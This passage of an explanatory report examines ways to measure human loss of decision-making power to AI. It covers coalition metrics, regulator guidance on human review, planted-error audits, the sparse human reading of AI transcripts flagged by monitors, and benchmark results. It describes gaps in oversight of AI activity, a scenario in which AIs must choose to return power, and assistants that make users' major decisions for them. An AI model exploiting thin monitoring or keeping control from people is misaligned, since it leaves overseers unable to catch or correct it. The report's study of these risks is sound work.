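Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for groups. Their RAND model, published in April 2026, starts from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to fix a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

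As an illustration, imagine that a council committee of five decides by majority vote whether to build on the town's forest. Any three members can carry the decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to them if AI systems take over seats:

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
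| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five votes. This sharp initial drop makes the count useful as an early warning, but it exaggerates the immediate loss, since any three of the four people can still outvote everyone else. With two AI seats, the people can carry a decision on their own only if all three of them agree. With three, the AIs can carry any decision on their own, and the two people need at least one AI's vote.

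The count also treats the three AI members as separate voters. If they are copies of one model and always vote the same way, that model decides every outcome.

Moon and Boudreaux call the process in the table AI enfranchisement, one of three routes by which they think people can lose agency. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the council cut the committee from five people to three and then to one, every coalition would still be entirely human, but the minimal coalitions would shrink from three members to two and then one, and their number would fall from ten to three and then one. Someone who looked only for AI members would miss this change. The third route is agenda control.

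Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That description also fits a committee of five that has agreed to act only unanimously, because its one decisive coalition is the whole committee. The metrics therefore have to be read together and over time.

The coalition count doesn't capture the reasons people couldn't return from the end state. Boudreaux gives three in the RAND interview: the AIs would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. A council that could still vote to take back its seats would be in a much better position than one that couldn't, even if both had three AI members. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend checking separately whether an organisation could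 restore human decision-making.

### When the AI only advises

The committee could also keep five human members who all ask the same assistant how to vote. Suppose the assistant's lean determined 72 of every 100 votes, the same share as the agent's lean determined of the Greenfields analysts' choices of method, and the other 28 split evenly. Each member would vote the assistant's way 86% of the time, and the committee would do so 98% of the time, because one or two dissenters can't change a majority. Even if each member voted the assistant's way only 60% of the time, the committee would do so 68% of the time. In both cases, all ten minimal coalitions would consist only of humans.

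The coalition metrics can capture this only if the people applying them count the assistant as a member of the coalition. To decide whether to count it, they would first have to measure how much people follow it.

Agenda control is even harder to count. If the council could build on any of 20 sites and an AI draws up a shortlist of four, the members choose between the sites in only six of the 190 possible pairs, unless somebody asks about a site that isn't on the list. Boudreaux calls this kind of influence "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options they never saw. A human clerk who drew up the shortlist would have the same power. The council could test for this influence by occasionally having someone make a second list without AI and recording how often the committee picks a site that was only on the second list.

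Evidence from hiring shows that a formal count of human deciders can be misleading. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the law firm Keystone Law (2026). Most thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

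In the regulator's case study, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats her rejections of the reds as solely automated decisions, even though she clicked the button. It asks whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. This test is close to Aghion and Tirole's concept of real authority.

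Thirty employers are too few to show how common the practice is. The regulator also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff said they automated rejections entirely.

### Seven practical indicators

Researchers and employers could measure each step from individual deference to lost control more directly. The timings in this table are estimates, not findings:

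| Indicator | What it tracks | How early it would move | What could mislead | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate, tested with planted errors | Whether people still check | Within weeks | A low rate may only mean a good AI; reviewers may expect a test | Employers |
| Time per decision | Whether people have a chance to judge | Within weeks | Experience makes people faster; averages hide neglected cases | Employers and their software suppliers |
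| Assigned-lean audit | Whether the AI's preference settles the choice | Before any skill is lost | Test questions may be unusual; persuasion looks like deference | Whoever can set the AI's instructions |
| Scheduled unaided test | Loss of skill | Months to years | Low effort; changes in the difficulty of cases | Employers and licensing bodies |
| Similarity of decisions across organisations | Whether effects accumulate | Once many organisations use the same system | People also agree when there is a right answer | Scattered among organisations |
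| Log classifier | How often people hand over judgment | Within weeks | Changes in the classifier, the users or the topics | AI companies |
| Recovery after an outage | Whether people can go back | Late | Work may simply wait for the AI to return | Employers |

Most of these measurements apply mainly to the argument that small acts of deference add up. To test the argument from competition, an organisation would also have to record the share of all its decisions that still reach a person.

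### What a low override rate can hide

In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log every time a reviewer overrides an AI, and why. This is worth doing, but the override rate means little without knowing how often the AI is wrong. For example, managers at two firms could both override 1.8% of a chatbot's recommendations, always correctly. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time at the first firm and 10% of the time at the second, the managers catch 90% of its mistakes at the first but only 18% at the second.

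The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose would distinguish the two cases. The regulator suggests a similar option it calls mystery shopping, which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful. A firm would need about 80 planted errors at the start and another 80 later to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. A large department could manage that, but few firms could track each manager separately.

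Planting errors can also change how carefully people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) studied this with a Claude model that reviewed financial drafts, each containing either no error or one planted wrong figure. The instructions set the time to look up one line at three minutes and the time lost by missing an error at ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the way the paper's theory predicted.

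The test provides no direct evidence about people. But if managers respond in a similar way, they will be unusually alert when a firm announces that it is planting errors in one application in twenty. The firm would get a more accurate result by planting fewer errors over a longer period.

The AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line, and all of them when it could look up nine. It missed errors because it hadn't looked at the right line. When a manager misses a mistake, a firm should likewise record whether she opened the file that contained it. She may need a smaller workload if she didn't open the file, or practice if she did.

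Another problem, raised in a reply to the LessWrong post, is that tests like this tend to cover the failures people expect. They can also miss why oversight fails after someone has noticed a mistake. A reviewer may keep quiet for fear of liability, or her organisation may take months to respond. A better test would run until someone has corrected the planted error.

### How much people have time to see

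Boudreaux would also track how much time and space people have to decide, and whether an AI's authority covers one task or many. Time is easy to measure, but an average can hide what the regulator found. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates, four minutes on each of 30 amber ones and five seconds on each of 50 red ones. Her average is over three minutes per candidate, though half of them got five seconds. Firms should report time separately for the candidates the AI favours and those it doesn't.

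The number of cases per reviewer may give an even earlier warning, because it can rise before anyone starts to skim. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (October 2026) reported that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture had called human oversight untenable in a shrinking workforce. That is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the department could publish how many AI outputs each remaining employee has to review.

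AI companies' own research departments show how such figures might look at a later stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. It separates three things companies hand to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what work to do or approve.

Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer.

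A random sample of fifty transcripts would almost certainly include an example of anything that happens in a tenth of all transcripts. But if a problem occurs in only one in 10,000, the sample would almost certainly miss it, even though there could be thousands of cases a week. People therefore depend on the automated monitors to find transcripts that show rare problems.

Decision-making is the least advanced of the three, and people still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps. However, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This figure comes closest of these to measuring who decides, but it is Anthropic's own rating, and leading a project isn't the same as choosing which projects to fund.

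Anthropic also reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. This gives the company a strong reason to ask people for less input. If the figure falls, people may be answering faster, or Claude may have stopped asking them.

### Changing the advice or taking it away

An assigned-lean audit would use coin flips to decide which option the AI favours, as the Greenfields trial did. It can detect influence before anyone has lost skill. An employer should use it only when both options are defensible, because randomised advice could otherwise harm a candidate.

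If people choose each of two options about half the time on average, an audit would need about 200 independent decisions to have a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point effect. Detecting a five-point effect would take more than 3,000. A single employer could therefore detect strong influence, but it would probably need the AI supplier's help to detect a small effect that added up across many firms.

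An auditor could adapt the design of *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to receive different kinds of AI advice without telling them that other kinds existed. Each clinician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice, which showed how clinicians decided unaided. The researchers then compared the quality of the clinicians' decisions with a simulation in which clinicians always followed each AI. If an audit found no difference in quality, the clinicians would be adding little to the results.

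One unaided case per person is enough to compare groups on a given day, but not to detect lost skill. After months of working with an AI, even a manager's unaided decisions reflect what she has learned or forgotten. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials by how they assign AI use. In an interleaved trial, each person does some tasks with AI and others without. In a parallel trial, separate groups work with and without it throughout. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start using it at different times.

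A parallel or stepped-wedge trial is more useful for measuring lost skill. A large employer could introduce a chatbot to one office at a time, in random order, and every few months have staff in all the offices judge the same candidates unaided. The offices still waiting for the chatbot would be the comparison group. This staggered rollout would also match the way many firms introduce software.

### Comparing organisations, logs and outages

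Data from one organisation can't show whether effects accumulate. If ten firms each rejected 80% of their applicants and made their decisions independently, about 11% of people who applied to all ten would be rejected everywhere. If all ten used the same ranking and the same cut-off, the figure would be 80%.

The real figure would be well above 11% even without AI, because some candidates are worse than others. A researcher would have to check whether the overlap grew when firms adopted the same system, and whether it grew more than it did among firms using different systems. Each firm sees only its own rejections, so a regulator or a shared supplier would have to combine the data.

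AI companies can most easily count instances of deference in chat logs, and outsiders depend on them for the data. In the pilot that gave three outside groups access to data on Claude, Anthropic excluded Team and Enterprise customers and those using its API, so the results leave out much of the work that firms delegate. Anthropic also redacted or removed clusters of results covering about 3% to 4% of conversations, most of which described how people got around its safeguards.

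An apparent trend in the logs may come from a change in the classifier that labels them. Anthropic's researchers warn that their cluster descriptions are sometimes uncharitable, partly because the instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly. If a new classifier wrongly labelled an extra 0.03% of conversations as severe reality distortion, the measured rate would rise from 0.076% to 0.106%, an increase of about 40%, even if users' behaviour had not changed. To guard against this, the company could keep an old sample of conversations and run each new classifier on it.

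An outage simultaneously tests whether people notice the problem, remember how to do the work and find the time to do it. The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing in advance how long it must stand in for the AI. A one-hour outage tests very little if everyone waits for the chatbot to come back. A planned two-week outage would be more informative, particularly if the employer recorded performance each day. Park and colleagues regard recovery after the AI is removed as a way to distinguish their model from models of simple gradual decline, which predict a return to the old level. But a slow recovery alone wouldn't show a tipping point.

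### Slower recovery and wider swings

Ecologists use changes in the speed of recovery as a more general warning. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) explains that as some systems approach a tipping point, the forces that return them to normal after a disturbance weaken. These systems then recover more slowly, and they also fluctuate more widely because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

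A simple equation shows how the two signs are connected. Let the deviation be how far a firm's weekly use of AI is from its usual level:

this week's deviation = λ × last week's deviation + a new random disturbance

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the part of a disturbance that remains after a week. It also determines the variance, a measure of how widely usage swings, which equals the variance of the weekly disturbances divided by 1 − λ²:

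| λ | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Variance, compared with that of the weekly disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 3.1 weeks | 2.8 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 5.3 times |
| 0.95 | 13.5 weeks | 10.3 times |

The same slowing occurs in Park and colleagues' equations. When people are highly skilled and delegate little, the equation for p, the share of work they delegate, is approximately:

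change in p = −γ(1 − a)p

Here a is the AI's skill, and γ is how strongly people respond to the difference between its skill and theirs. As a approaches 1, a temporary rise in delegation takes longer to fade, ten times as long at a = 0.95 as at a = 0.5. A dip in people's skill without any extra delegation would recover about as fast as before, so an employer would be more likely to see the slowdown in usage records than in the results of a refresher course.

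But the warning could easily come too late. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people's average skill collapsed at an AI skill of around 0.85, when recovery would take only about three times as long as at 0.5. Random fluctuations had pushed people across the boundary before the skilled state itself became unstable. A sudden change, such as the release of a much better model, has a similar effect because there are no preceding months of slowing recovery to measure.

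Detecting these signs also requires long, steady records. If the true λ were 0.5, an estimate from a year of weekly figures would typically be off by about 0.12 in either direction, so a firm would struggle to tell a real rise to 0.7 from chance. During that year, its AI supplier might release several new models, each of which could make usage swing more widely without bringing a tipping point closer.

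Some systems may speed up before a shift instead of slowing down. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) cites work on "critical speeding up" as a warning, as well as on critical slowing down. Slower recovery also doesn't show which way a system will tip, since a workforce that depended on AI but was close to returning to human judgment could show it too.

### Testing the assistant before people use it

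The earliest possible measurement is of the AI's own behaviour. *HumanAgencyBench* consists of 3,000 simulated user messages, 500 for each of six behaviours that its creators think support people's agency. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and helped select the best ones, and OpenAI's o3 scored the assistants' answers by deducting points from ten. For example, an assistant lost seven points if it simply gave the solution to a student who had asked to be guided through a problem.

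The researchers tested 25 models:

| Behaviour | Average score | Some of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% | 12 older models scored under 10%, four of the newest 62% to 81% |
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42% | Anthropic's models averaged 25%, Meta's 56% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% | xAI's models did best, at 51% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% | xAI's models averaged 18%, Anthropic's 60% |
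| Encouraging learning | 34% | The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33% | Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94%, Claude 4 models 12% to 24% |

The fourth behaviour, "Defer Important Decisions", is the most relevant to deference to AI, though the name refers to the AI deferring to the user. In the tests, someone asks the AI to make a major choice, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on its answer. The models typically expressed hesitation and then made a recommendation anyway.

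The fall in Claude's scores for social boundaries shows why repeated testing is useful. A new model can lose a behaviour that the previous one had, even if it is more capable. Testing would reveal such a drop on the day of release, long before a study of users could detect its effects.

What the scores mean for people is harder to determine. The test of value manipulation uses odd preferences, such as caring deeply about palindromes, and checks whether the assistant respects them at the expense of something like money. An assistant that did badly on this test might still respect a user's religion or politics. Some users also know what they want and would be annoyed by clarifying questions. The creators discourage using the results as a leaderboard or a target.

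When 468 people assessed 900 of the answers, o3's marks agreed only moderately with their average, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual people agreed less with the average of the others, at 0.32. This suggests that o3 is a reasonable marker by human standards, and that people don't share a clear idea of what supporting agency looks like.

The tests cover single replies to imaginary users, so they can't show whether an assistant gradually takes over someone's decisions during a long conversation. The 25 models also date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers could connect the scores to people's behaviour by randomly assigning users to assistants that score high or low on leaving decisions to the user, then measuring how often each group follows the assistant when it leans toward a randomly chosen option.

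### Asking people whether they feel dependent

Surveys can reach people whose chats and work records researchers will never see. But people can misjudge their own abilities, as the Turkish students did when they overestimated their exam results. Beacock and colleagues found that people could also feel stronger and weaker at the same time. Travis, an American who used AI to improve his data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". If a survey had asked him only whether AI made him more capable, he might have answered yes, no or not sure.

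A better survey would ask separately about different kinds of agency. Elsa, a German actor and writer in the same study, felt powerless over AI's effects on society and said, "I can't stop it." An overall score could hide that feeling in people who also found AI helpful at work.

Survey questions about behaviour would probably be more informative than questions about feelings. A hiring manager, for example, could report when she last chose a candidate before consulting a chatbot, or when she last changed its shortlist. If researchers repeated these questions every year and also tested a small sample of respondents without AI, they could find out which answers predict a loss of skill. They would also need to include people who have stopped using AI.

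### Audits and official monitoring

As of June 2026, RAND was still developing its model into what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also want minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. For now, an informal website called *Tracking AI Influence* gathers public indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, which is not the same as measuring how much influence people have lost.

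*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) calls for audits of both the accuracy of AI risk scores and how US government fraud examiners use them. Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, set a minimum standard for what AI companies disclose about handing over research to AI. Companies currently publish figures on this voluntarily, and each chooses its own measures. A common standard would let officials compare companies' figures and make it harder for a company to stop publishing a figure once it looked bad.

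Britain has gone further with decisions about individuals. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft puts more emphasis on whether the person involved can understand the system, and under it occasional spot checks don't count as sufficient human involvement. In its impact assessment that May, ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations were applying the requirement inconsistently.

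Officials are paying attention to whether people really decide, but they don't yet measure it regularly. The regulator's recruitment inquiry covered 30 employers at one point in time. The rules concern decisions with significant effects on particular people, so they wouldn't cover a council whose residents all sent in similar letters about a forest.

The rules also protect applicants more than they protect the hiring manager's influence. An employer can comply by making sure the manager gives every candidate real consideration, or by letting the software decide alone and giving applicants the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. The second option may be fair to applicants, but in Moon and Boudreaux's terms it is human disenfranchisement.
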